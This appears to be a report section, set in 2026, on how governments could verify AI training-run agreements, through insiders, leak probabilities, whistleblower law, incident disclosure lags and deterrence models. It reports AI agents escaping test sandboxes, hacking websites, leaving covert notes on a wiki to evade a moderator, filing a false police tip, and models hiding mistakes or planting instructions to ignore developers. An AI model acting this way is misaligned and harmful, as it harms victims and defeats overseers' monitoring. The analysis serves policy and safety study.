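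The departures of autumn 2026 drew far more attention. Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), and Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported more than 125 million views. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of racing towards AI that improves itself. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his first shares were due. Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

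An interview in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) called Coxon a whistleblower, but he revealed no hidden event. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would have to "cut corners" in the future. A foreign government could learn from the interview how some staff felt, but not whether any notice was true.

About three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. In its first statement, reported in The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information. Part of the dispute concerns METR, a nonprofit AI evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak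 said the company told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he had never shared the company's intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that he worried OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described. In the statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. In their open letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models.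 They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The letter revealed no concealed training run or incident.

Wang had also signed a petition asking the US government to slow AI development. She counted 1,386 signatures and guessed that they represented 8–10% of employees at the leading companies. Many staff are evidently willing to criticise their industry in public, but revealing a secret is a much bigger step. The dismissals may make people more cautious about talking even to evaluators their employer has approved.

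### Deciding whether to believe an insider

A foreign government that hears such an account will first want to know how the person found out. Kokotajlo had not approved or run the test in India. He said that others had told him about the missing approval, and Microsoft's admission did more to confirm it than his account did. Governments can't expect an admission in most cases, but they can ask for documents, or for details to compare with what they already know. If an engineer names a site and a starting date, for instance, analysts can check them against satellite images and chip deliveries.

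Anyone assessing a disclosure also has to consider the source's motives. A dismissed employee may exaggerate, and someone hoping for money or asylum has a reason to tell officials what they want to hear. An intelligence service could send a false informant to provoke an accusation that its government can disprove.

Public denials often leave the question open. OpenAI has not described the breach of trust it says it found, and outsiders can't see the evidence. According to thezvi, most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record in earlier disputes. In one of those disputes, Leopold Aschenbrenner said OpenAI had fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to its board. A government would probably judge by reputation too, and rival governments rarely think well of each other's companies.

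### How long can 500 people keep a secret?

The physicist David Robert Grimes proposed a formula for the chance that a secret comes out. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that thousands of scientists could not have faked the Moon landings or hidden a cure for cancer. He assumed that one leak, deliberate or accidental, is enough to expose a secret, and that leaks occur independently of one another. If the number of people who know stays constant, the formula is

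L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

where L is the probability of exposure within t years, N the number of people who know and p the probability that any one of them leaks in a given year. The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that everybody stays quiet for a year, so the expression in square brackets is the chance of at least one leak in that year.

Grimes treats this yearly chance as the average number of leaks per year, which is only approximately right. The error is small for 500 people but grows with the size of the group. The yearly chance can't exceed one, so in his model even a conspiracy of a million people would take three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure.

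He estimated p from three scandals. For the mass surveillance programme PRISM, which Edward Snowden exposed, he assumed that all 30,000 employees of the US National Security Agency had known for six years. For the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left men with syphilis untreated, he assumed that 6,700 people had known for 25 years. For flawed forensic work at the FBI, he assumed that 500 people had known for six years. He also assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. The resulting leak rates range from about 4 in a million per person per year for PRISM to 245 in a million for the FBI.

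| Time | Chance of exposure, 500 people, lowest rate | Chance of exposure, 500 people, highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.2% | 11% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 44% |
| 10 years | 2.0% | 68% |
| 25 years | 5.0% | 94% |

The secret would have an even chance of lasting more than three centuries at the lowest rate and six years at the highest. The highest rate comes from the FBI case, where Grimes assumed that 500 people had an even chance of keeping a secret for six years, so the six-year result is not an independent finding.

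Grimes published a correction five weeks after the paper. His original formula was wrong when the number of people who know changes over time. It implied that the chance of a secret having come out could fall as the people who knew it died, which is impossible. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the multiplication by t with an integral that adds up the risk over the whole period:

L = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ [1 − (1 − p)^N(s)] ds)

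The figures for a constant group of 500 don't change. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses the corrected formula but takes its leak rate from the earlier paper, so it adds no evidence about how often people leak.

The correction matters for AI companies because their employees change jobs often, and California, where many of them work, doesn't let employers ban staff from joining a competitor. If 100 of the 500 leave each year and their replacements also learn the secret, 1,000 people will know it after five years. At the highest rate, the corrected formula gives a 57% chance of exposure by then, compared with 44% for a group whose members never change.

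Even the corrected formula can't predict how long an AI company will keep a secret, because the leak rates come from organisations unlike AI companies. Grimes studied government agencies, whose staff can go to prison for revealing classified programmes. An AI researcher who moves to a competitor may discuss old projects with new colleagues and face no more than a lawsuit. Buck says that some companies follow rumours about their rivals quite well, and that researchers occasionally tell him what sound like important commercial secrets.

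The three cases are also a poor sample. Grimes could only use secrets that had come out, which tends to make the leak rate too high. But he also deliberately overestimated how many people knew, which makes the rate too low. If only 3,000 people at the National Security Agency had known about PRISM, that case would yield a rate ten times higher. Tuskegee hardly counts as a secret, since the doctors published their results in medical journals for decades.

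The importance of keeping the group small does carry over. Grimes thought that secrets last mainly because few people know them, so a government that wanted to hide a training run would do best to tell most of the engineers that it was something else.

### Legal protection on each side

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. SB 53's protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it does not protect an engineer who only knows the size of a training run. California's general whistleblower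 law covers that engineer, but only for reporting a suspected violation of law.

The danger an employee reports under SB 53 must come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Hiding a training run from a foreign government poses no such danger by itself. An employee who revealed it might have no protection unless American law also required the company to report the run truthfully.

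European law comes closer to covering such a case. The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and protects former employees and contractors as well as current staff. They may go to the press in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act. The AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ operations in training, so someone who reveals that a company skipped this notice is reporting a breach of the Act. It's less clear whether the duty covers a model that the company never sells in Europe.

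US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a matching bill in the House. The legislation would protect employees and contractors who report security weaknesses or legal violations in AI to regulators, Congress or their employer, and would bar companies from making them waive that protection.

In 2019 China's cabinet, the State Council, called for rewards and protection for insiders who report serious violations to Chinese regulators. But China's laws on state secrets and espionage are broad enough to make disclosure abroad extremely dangerous. Supplying state secrets to a foreign organisation can bring life imprisonment or, in the gravest cases, death. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to travel to the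 United States.

Chinese employees do sometimes speak out publicly. In July 2025 an anonymous author who claimed to work on Huawei's Pangu models alleged, in a long post on the software-sharing site GitHub, that the team had repackaged competitors' models and presented them as its own. Huawei's laboratory had denied a similar accusation a day earlier. Readers could not confirm who the author was, but anyone abroad could read this specific claim about how a Chinese company had trained its models.

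If insiders are much more likely to talk in one country than in the other, an absence of leaks is stronger evidence that the first country has concealed nothing. As an invented example, suppose each government starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the other has concealed a run. Suppose a concealed American run has a 40% chance of leaking each year, and a concealed Chinese run 5%. After two years without a leak, Beijing's estimate should fall to about 8%, but Washington's only to 18%.

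Americans who oppose the agreement could then argue that in practice it binds only their own side. Washington might ask for more inspections in China than it accepts at home, and Beijing would probably refuse. Intelligence services can reduce the imbalance, and the CIA has openly tried to recruit Chinese officials with videos in Mandarin. But a government can rarely show the public what a spy has told it. The openness of American companies also makes work harder for China's analysts, who have to sort real disclosures from many rumours.

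### Giving employees a part in the agreement

States could depend less on chance leaks if they agreed on a formal reporting channel. In a RAND working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues proposed that employees be able to view some of their employer's claims in confidence and meet the other side's inspectors regularly and in person. An engineer who read that a run used 10²⁶ operations could then tell an inspector that the true figure was twice as high, without handing over any code. If everyone on the team attends such meetings, the company can't easily tell who reported a problem. The proposal also includes anonymous reports and financial rewards.

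Inspectors could also question employees. A team can agree on a false story, but its members may struggle to tell it consistently. Baker and colleagues suggested limiting the questions to a narrow list agreed in advance, so that interviews don't become a way to collect trade secrets. They noted that better lie detectors would help but advised against developing them, because governments could abuse them.

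A state could also offer asylum to foreign employees who report a violation, and to their families. This would help people who have the most to fear from their own government. In 2002, the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to take scientists and their relatives abroad for interviews. However, a rival would probably see asylum for AI engineers as a recruitment scheme, since they would take years of valuable knowledge with them. Both sides might find resettlement in a neutral country easier to accept.

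Researchers disagree about how well whistleblower programmes and interviews would work. Scher and Thiergart thought they would probably be effective and cited strong precedents, while Baker and colleagues were more cautious. Staff programmes need no new technology and could start quickly, but a government could give the work to a small group of loyal people and keep them under surveillance. National intelligence agencies can operate without the other state's consent, though their findings are harder for third countries to verify.

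AI may weaken all these methods. If AI systems take over most of the engineering, a company will need fewer people to train a model, so there will be fewer potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues suggested that states could require developers to train AI systems that do engineering to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A developer could remove that training before starting a secret run, but the people who removed it would also know about the run.

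## How long the AI incidents of 2026 took to come out

The AI incidents that became public between July and October 2026 had taken between five days and about eleven months to do so. In most of them, a model that its developer was training or testing reached the internet and interfered with someone else's website or computers. The US-China incident channel was not yet working, so companies, victims and outside researchers disclosed these incidents for their own reasons. The dates still give some idea of how long a government might wait for evidence of an incident that its rival failed to report.

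### Eleven incidents and their dates

The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) gives most of the public dates below. The other dates come from companies, researchers, police and press reports. The figures in brackets show how long each incident took to become public, counted from its first known day. Where only the month is known, they give the shortest possible time.

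| Incident | When it happened | When the company or tester knew | When the victim knew | When the public knew | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July | 16 July (5 days); OpenAI came forward on 21 July (10 days) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| UK AI Security Institute's test agents act on the live internet | 25–28 July | By 5 August | Unclear | By 5 August (11 days) | The institute |
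| Meta model hacks a company | May | Late July | Unclear | 5 August (at least 66 days) | Meta |
| OpenAI agents use a German wiki as a message board | By 19 June | Apparently by August | June | 7 September (at least 80 days) | Outside researchers |
| Claude sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October (83 days) | The police and Anthropic |
| Claude models hack three organisations | From April | 23 July | By 30 July | 30 July (at least 91 days) | Anthropic |
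| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 24 September | By 24 September | 24 September (98 days) | Australia's prime minister |
| Agents try to hack a US Education Department site | 17 June | Unclear | 25 September | 25 September (100 days) | Transluce |
| Google's Gemini hacks three companies | May | Late July | Unclear | 18 September (at least 110 days) | Google, after a newspaper's inquiry |
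| Agents try to hack Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Unclear | 28 September | 30 September (125 days) | Transluce |
| Claude hacks a fourth organisation | January | By September | By September | September (at least 7 months) | Anthropic |

Nine of the eleven incidents took more than two months to become public. In the two faster cases, someone was already watching. Hugging Face detected the intruders in its own systems, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was running the tests in which its agents misbehaved. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two hacking challenges, according to its technical paper, quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026).

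The Philadelphia case has the most complete set of dates. On 18 July, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a police form about an unsolved murder and claimed to have seen someone near the scene. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. A spam filter caught the tip, so no investigator saw it.

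Anthropic found the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The police learned of the incident 81 days after it happened, and Anthropic didn't know about it for the first 72. The police called the delay in "detecting and reporting" unacceptable, but a faster reporting rule would have shortened only the last nine days.

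An OpenAI agent got into the Australian government's public portal for Medicare statistics on 18 June, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September after a call with Sam Altman. The portal held totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had not reached personal information. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach. Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian govt website* described the breach as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

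### What OpenAI's staff saw before they understood it

OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, but its staff had seen signs of trouble for almost two months. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in training discovered in May that they could leave notes for one another in Artifactory, a store of software packages on the company's research network. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access.

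On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' heavy use brought Artifactory down, and responders then found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They shut down that copy of Artifactory and reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July. They let cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July, and agents found another way out the next day.

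Several people at OpenAI therefore knew some of the facts before the attack began. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered. OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, it could have acted sooner on some of the early signals.

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. If a foreign government had asked OpenAI that day whether its agents were responsible, it would probably have said in good faith that it had no reason to think so.

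The two companies solved the case by comparing evidence. After a separate alert on 19 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because an attacker had taken them. Its investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. States that shared incident details could match evidence in the same way, possibly before the victim settled on a wrong suspect.

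OpenAI (2026) published its first account, an outline of the attack, on 21 July, ten days after the attack began. The technical report it promised then followed five weeks later, on 26 August, and revealed the history of missed warnings. Almost everything known about those warnings comes from OpenAI, although the security firm CrowdStrike checked key findings and METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour.

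### Records that bystanders kept

Agents that use the internet leave records with people who have no connection to their developer. In June, a moderator of the German wiki DSeWiki found AI agents exchanging messages on the site and began deleting the messages, according to SiliconANGLE. The agents made backups, and according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, one gave its backup page a name beginning with "ZZZ" because the moderator was deleting in alphabetical order.

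OpenAI employees started visiting the wiki after the agents stopped, which suggests that the company knew what had happened. Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reported on 7 September that OpenAI had said nothing publicly for weeks. The company confirmed the incident only after outside researchers had found the messages. Two days after Nolan's report, Fortune published *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites* (2026).

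Some of the evidence about the American and Canadian government sites came from the Portuguese web archive Arquivo.pt, which lets visitors save a page on request. Agents used this feature to fetch pages through the archive, which kept copies of what they requested. Researchers from the AI research organisation Transluce and several partners searched those copies. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 200,000 requests to an Education Department site on 17 June. One was a crude, failed attempt to make the site's database ignore its own filters.

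The agents were probably trying to answer a question from DeepSearchQA, a Google test of how well models find obscure facts online. The figures they looked up match a question in the test about school counsellors and race-related bullying in four states. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a label beginning with "oai", which suggests a link to OpenAI, although anyone could add such a label.

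In the Canadian case, the archive held 899 requests concerning divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and 13 of them contained hacking attempts. Cable and colleagues told the Canadian government on 28 September and published their findings two days later. They found the tactics similar to those of agents they had already linked to OpenAI, but did not confidently attribute the attempts to the company. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had given Canadian officials an initial briefing.

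If an agreement had required notice of such an attempt, Canada would have known after four months that something had happened, but not which country had failed to report it. Exposing a missing notice requires evidence of who was responsible as well as of the event. The Canadian records, which nobody had created for this purpose, provided little evidence of who was responsible. If the agents had contacted the Canadian site directly, Arquivo.pt would have had no copies.

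### One contractor's fault and four announcements

Irregular is a startup that runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers. In some of its tests, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model treated the test as a simulation without internet access, but the test computers were online because of a configuration mistake. Models from four developers attacked real organisations.

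*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the developers about the incidents in late July. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins on 30 July, and Meta disclosed one on 5 August. By the end of August, The Next Web had reported that Irregular also ran the tests behind similar incidents at OpenAI. These were separate from the Hugging Face attack, which began in OpenAI's own test environment. On 18 September, Google confirmed three break-ins after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Gemini had guessed passwords in one case and found login details in a public code repository in the other two.

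Anthropic and Google had similar incidents to report and heard of the fault at about the same time, but Google's became public 50 days later. The work of checking records and contacting victims could explain some of the gap. But Google disclosed its cases only when a newspaper asked, which suggests it could have done so earlier.

Nobody has fully explained when the warning signs first appeared. Anthropic says it began searching its test records on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests that day. Members of Congress asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual traffic before then. Anthropic's first reply did not answer the question, so they asked again in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar.

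Constantin argued that the common cause changes how people should interpret the events. If four companies independently lose control of their models, the problem is with the models, whereas one badly configured test points to poor management of a supplier. A foreign government that received four notices with no mention of the contractor could easily mistake the faulty test for four independent failures. Knowing about the shared contractor could also help a government find a missing notice. Once Anthropic and Meta had disclosed their incidents, a rival government that knew of Irregular's role could have asked which other developers used the same tests.

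### How one exposure led to others

Many of the incidents in the table came out because of the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic started its search in response to OpenAI's disclosure and went through more than 141,000 test runs, as Fortune (2026) reported. This first scan missed a batch of records, and a wider one uncovered the January case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Anthropic eventually scanned 481 million records, and all four of its break-ins occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

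The review that Anthropic began in July also led to its October disclosures, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. In one case, the company had asked Claude Mythos 5 to work out where a photograph was taken. The model couldn't click through a government property map as a person would, so it found access codes and queried the map's server directly. In another case, the model obtained data from a state agency without paying the usual fee.

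The American government also learned of these cases late. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic found them in late September and told the White House's new Super Intelligence Force on 9 October, the day it published its report. Officials responded that AI companies must now notify affected parties. The government already knew of similar activity by OpenAI's agents, but it could hardly have notified another country of Anthropic's cases before Anthropic reported them.

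Anthropic's report did not name the agencies, partly because some had asked it not to. In late October, IBTimes UK's *Claude Bypassed a Paywall to Access US Election Data* described a very similar case in Georgia, where Claude had obtained vote totals without paying. The Georgia agency was probably the unnamed state agency in Anthropic's report. It can therefore take weeks for outsiders to get enough detail to check even a truthful report.

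These connections make the lags hard to interpret. The January break-in and the Philadelphia tip happened six months apart but came out within weeks of each other, because Anthropic was searching its records that autumn. The lag mostly depended on when somebody decided to look. If Hugging Face had not detected the intruders, several of the other incidents might still be secret.

For the same reason, the eleven cases aren't independent evidence. They come from a few months of unusual scrutiny, and none involves a Chinese developer. A government can't conclude from them that a Chinese incident would come out within four months, or that Chinese companies have had no such incidents.

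### Why the true lags are longer

The table probably makes exposure look faster than it is, because it can include only incidents that have already come out. Suppose ten incidents happen on the first day of each month from January to September. Of every ten, five come out after one month and five after six months, so the true average lag is 3.5 months. An analyst who counts the incidents known by the end of 1 October would find 65 of the 90, with an average lag of about 2.5 months.

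| Month of incident | Incidents that happened | Incidents known by 1 October | Average lag of known incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to April | 40 | 40 | 3.5 months |
| May to September | 50 | 25 | 1 month |
| All | 90 | 65 | 2.5 months |

The analyst misses 25 incidents and underestimates the average lag by a month. Companies also appear to have begun disclosing incidents much faster in May, but only because the slow half of the incidents since then is still hidden. Statisticians call this problem right truncation.

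Anthropic's list shows the same effect. On 30 July its oldest known break-in dated from April, so the longest lag was under four months. In September the company disclosed the January case, which raised the longest lag to at least seven months, and a later search could raise it again.

An analyst can reduce the bias by waiting a year before calculating the average for a given month, which gives the slower cases time to appear. But a government that wants to know whether its rival is being honest now can't easily wait that long. The average would also still leave out incidents that nobody ever discovers.

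### Reporting targets and incidents inside the company

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and set targets for reporting future ones. Any employee can now flag a suspected case for the company's safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Complex cases, especially those involving other organisations, go on a slower track with no stated number of days. The company may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, but says security or legal obligations can delay the details.

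These targets are voluntary, and they can't shorten the time before anyone notices an incident. Anthropic isn't bound by them, but its handling of the Philadelphia tip is a rough test. It told the police seven business days after finding the incident and published its report after nine, so it would have met the twelve-day target even though the police had gone almost twelve weeks without knowing. A foreign government would most want to hear quickly about the attack on Hugging Face and the intrusion in Australia, but those would probably have gone on the slower track, where OpenAI promises no particular speed.

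Several of the six incidents happened largely inside OpenAI. An unreleased model in the company's Astra family put instructions to ignore its developers' messages into summaries of its own work. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data. OpenAI took about eleven months to disclose the oldest of the six incidents, in which a model uploaded material to a public file-hosting service in October 2025.

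A training run can resemble these internal events more than the attack on Hugging Face, because it need not touch anyone else's computers. The lags in the table are therefore a poor guide to how long a concealed run would stay secret. The police had the false tip in their spam folder, the wiki's moderator had seen the agents' messages, and a Portuguese archive had saved their requests. But nobody outside OpenAI had a copy of the 27 summaries, and if the company had kept quiet about them, no victim would have complained.

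## When the prospect of later exposure deters a false or missing notice

A government considering hiding a training run has to weigh what it gains while the run stays secret against what it will lose if the run is discovered. A delay of a year or two before discovery doesn't by itself make hiding worthwhile. The chance of discovery matters more than the delay, and deterrence also requires a rival willing to respond. If the government expects its hidden project to put it permanently ahead, no later penalty is likely to deter it.

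### What the penalty has to outweigh

The model below uses made-up numbers, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that hiding a training run is worth b a month to a state for as long as the run stays secret. With probability p, the rival finds out after L months, and the state then suffers a one-off loss S. Otherwise the rival never finds out. The state discounts the future at a rate of r a month, so a loss of 100 after L months counts as 100 × e^(−rL) today.

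If the secret holds for ever, it is worth b/r today. If exposure comes after L months, the state has by then collected gains worth (b/r) × (1 − e^(−rL)), and it pays S, which counts as S × e^(−rL). Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives the expected value of concealment:

V = b/r − p e^(−rL) × (b/r + S)

Concealment doesn't pay if V is negative, which means that

S > (b/r) × (1/(p e^(−rL)) − 1)

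At a discount rate of 2% a month, a loss one year away counts for 79% of an immediate one. If the probability of exposure is 0.8 and exposure comes after three months, the penalty must exceed 16b, or sixteen months' worth of the benefit. If exposure comes after two years, the penalty must exceed 51b.

These figures are based on the assumption that an undiscovered secret benefits the state forever, which is unlikely because models go out of date so quickly. Suppose the advantage lasts only a year. Its total value is then (b/r) × (1 − e^(−12r)), or 10.7b. If exposure takes a year or longer, the state has gained this full amount, and the penalty has to exceed 10.7b/(p e^(−rL)). If exposure comes after three months, the state has gained only 2.9b. Its expected gain is 0.8 × 2.9b + 0.2 × 10.7b = 4.5b, and dividing by p e^(−rL), which is 0.75, gives a required penalty of about 6b.

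| Exposure lag | Permanent advantage, p = 0.8 | One-year advantage, p = 0.8 | One-year advantage, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16b | 6b | 48b |
| 12 months | 29b | 17b | 68b |
| 24 months | 51b | 22b | 86b |

With a one-year advantage, doubling the lag from 12 to 24 months raises the required penalty by about a quarter, while cutting the probability of exposure from 0.8 to 0.2 quadruples it. A slow route that catches most violations deters better than a fast one that catches few, because the penalty needed to deter the state is only 22b with the slow route, compared with 48b with the fast one.

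A 0.8 probability of later exposure may be realistic for an incident whose victim keeps records, but even 0.2 could be too high for a training run whose product the company never sells or describes.

The benefit b can also change. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) sets out a similar framework for weapons treaties, in which verification can deter evasion by making it easier to detect and less valuable. A state that hides a training run may have to keep the team small, spread the work over several sites and give up sales of the finished model, each of which makes the hidden run less useful.

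### A lead that no penalty can reach

The model so far assumes that the state will still be vulnerable to a penalty when its hidden project is exposed. But the project might give the state a lasting lead, for example if an AI system that automates AI research lets it advance much faster than every other country. By the time the rival learned of the project, it might no longer be able to impose a penalty that mattered.

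Let q be the probability that concealment wins such a lead before exposure, and W the value of the lead today. The required penalty then rises by

(q/(1 − q)) × W/(p e^(−rL))

Suppose the lead would be worth 1,000b. With a one-year advantage, a 12-month lag and p = 0.8, a 1% chance of winning it raises the required penalty from 17b to 33b, and a 5% chance raises it to about 101b. A longer lag raises the penalty further, because it gives the hidden project more time to succeed. At some point the required penalty exceeds any that the rival could impose.

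Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, sees the same limit on who would join an agreement. He argued in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) that two states will plausibly want to warn each other if neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. If a lead could be decisive, the country in front has no reason to take part.

Two states could join a notification agreement while both think a lasting lead is unlikely, and one could later change its mind. This would most likely happen when its researchers finish a model that dramatically speeds up their own work. The state would then have the strongest reason to withhold a notice, just when its rival would most want one.

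Uncertainty somewhat reduces the temptation to run a secret project, because a government can't know in advance that the project will succeed or that its rival isn't close behind with a secret project of its own. But a government that badly wants to win may accept poor odds, so the agreement needs a way to find a large run while it is still going on. Daley wrote that a system which detects a prohibited run only after the model has been trained and copied "provides information, not a warning".

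### Cooperation when evidence arrives late

In the model, S is a single loss. Between two states that exchange notices year after year, much of that loss may come from the exchange ending. Economists analyse such relationships as repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly. The classic results, known as folk theorems, show that patient players can sustain cooperation because each has future cooperation to lose. Most of this work assumes that players see each other's moves immediately.

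Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, dropped that assumption. In one of their examples, two friends who live far apart send each other gifts by post. Neither knows straight away how much effort the other has made, but the postmark shows which period a parcel belongs to.

In the simplest case, all evidence arrives within a known number of periods, K. Fudenberg and colleagues divide the game into K + 1 threads. If states decide every month whether to be honest and evidence takes up to 12 months to arrive, there are 13 threads. The first consists of months 1, 14, 27 and so on, and the second of months 2, 15, 28 and so on. In month 14 each state responds only to what happened in month 1, which both have observed by then. Each thread is therefore an ordinary repeated game in which all evidence arrives before the next move,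 with 13 months between moves.

The delay means that states must be more patient for cooperation to hold. Suppose honest notification is worth 1 a month to each state, cheating an honest partner is worth 2, mutual secrecy is worth nothing, and being cheated is worse than any of these. Without a delay, a state that cheats gains 1 once and then loses 1 in every later month. Cooperation can hold if each state values next month at least half as much as this one.

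With 13 threads, cooperation requires each state to value a payoff 13 months away at least half as much as one today. At a discount rate of 2% a month, a state values that later payoff 77% as much, so cooperation can survive, and it would do so with a lag of up to 33 months. If cheating were worth 5 instead of 2, the limit would fall to 10 months.

The players wait to respond even when the evidence is already there. If the second state retaliates based on secret intelligence, the first may not know why and may treat the retaliation as a fresh breach. Waiting makes it likely that everyone has seen the relevant evidence before anyone reacts.

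*Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) extends the folk theorem to fixed delays that differ between pairs of players. It also gives an example in which, for some levels of patience, the delay leaves fewer possible equilibria. In theory, players can still cooperate when evidence arrives late, but the delay can narrow the circumstances in which cooperation works.

AI notifications fit the conditions of these theorems poorly. The evidence needs a date, and a released model seldom shows when it was trained. Fudenberg and colleagues also cover cases in which lags have no upper limit and some evidence never arrives. Their result for two players who can't talk to each other requires that evidence almost always arrive within a long but finite time, and that it be almost perfectly accurate when it does. Their other result allows noisier evidence but requires the players to exchange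 messages every period.

The largest difference is that in the theorems, a player who cheats in one round faces the same choice, with the same payoffs, in the next. If one successful secret project can permanently change the balance of power between two states, the threat of ending cooperation later may not deter cheating.

### Certainty, severity and speed of punishment

Daniel Nagin of Carnegie Mellon University concluded from reviews of the research that the chance of getting caught deters crime far more than the length of the sentence. The evidence on the speed of punishment is thinner. In 2001, Nagin and Greg Pogarsky asked students whether they would drive after drinking in various circumstances, and a delay in the punishment made no clear difference to their answers.

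The best-known test of fast punishment is HOPE, a probation programme in Hawaii that responded to each violation with a short stay in jail, usually within days. In a trial with about 500 people, those in HOPE were 55% less likely than others on probation to be arrested for a new crime within a year. A later trial at four sites on the American mainland, with more than 1,500 people, showed no significant reduction in arrests. HOPE also made detection much more certain through frequent drug tests, so the Hawaiian result can't be attributed to speed alone.

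This research agrees with the model in giving priority to certainty, but it's weak evidence about governments. People on probation often act on impulse, whereas a state that hides a training run needs months of planning by officials who can discuss the risks. Those officials may pay more attention to severity than the typical offender does. They may also care less about distant consequences if they expect to have left office by then.

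### Iklé's question

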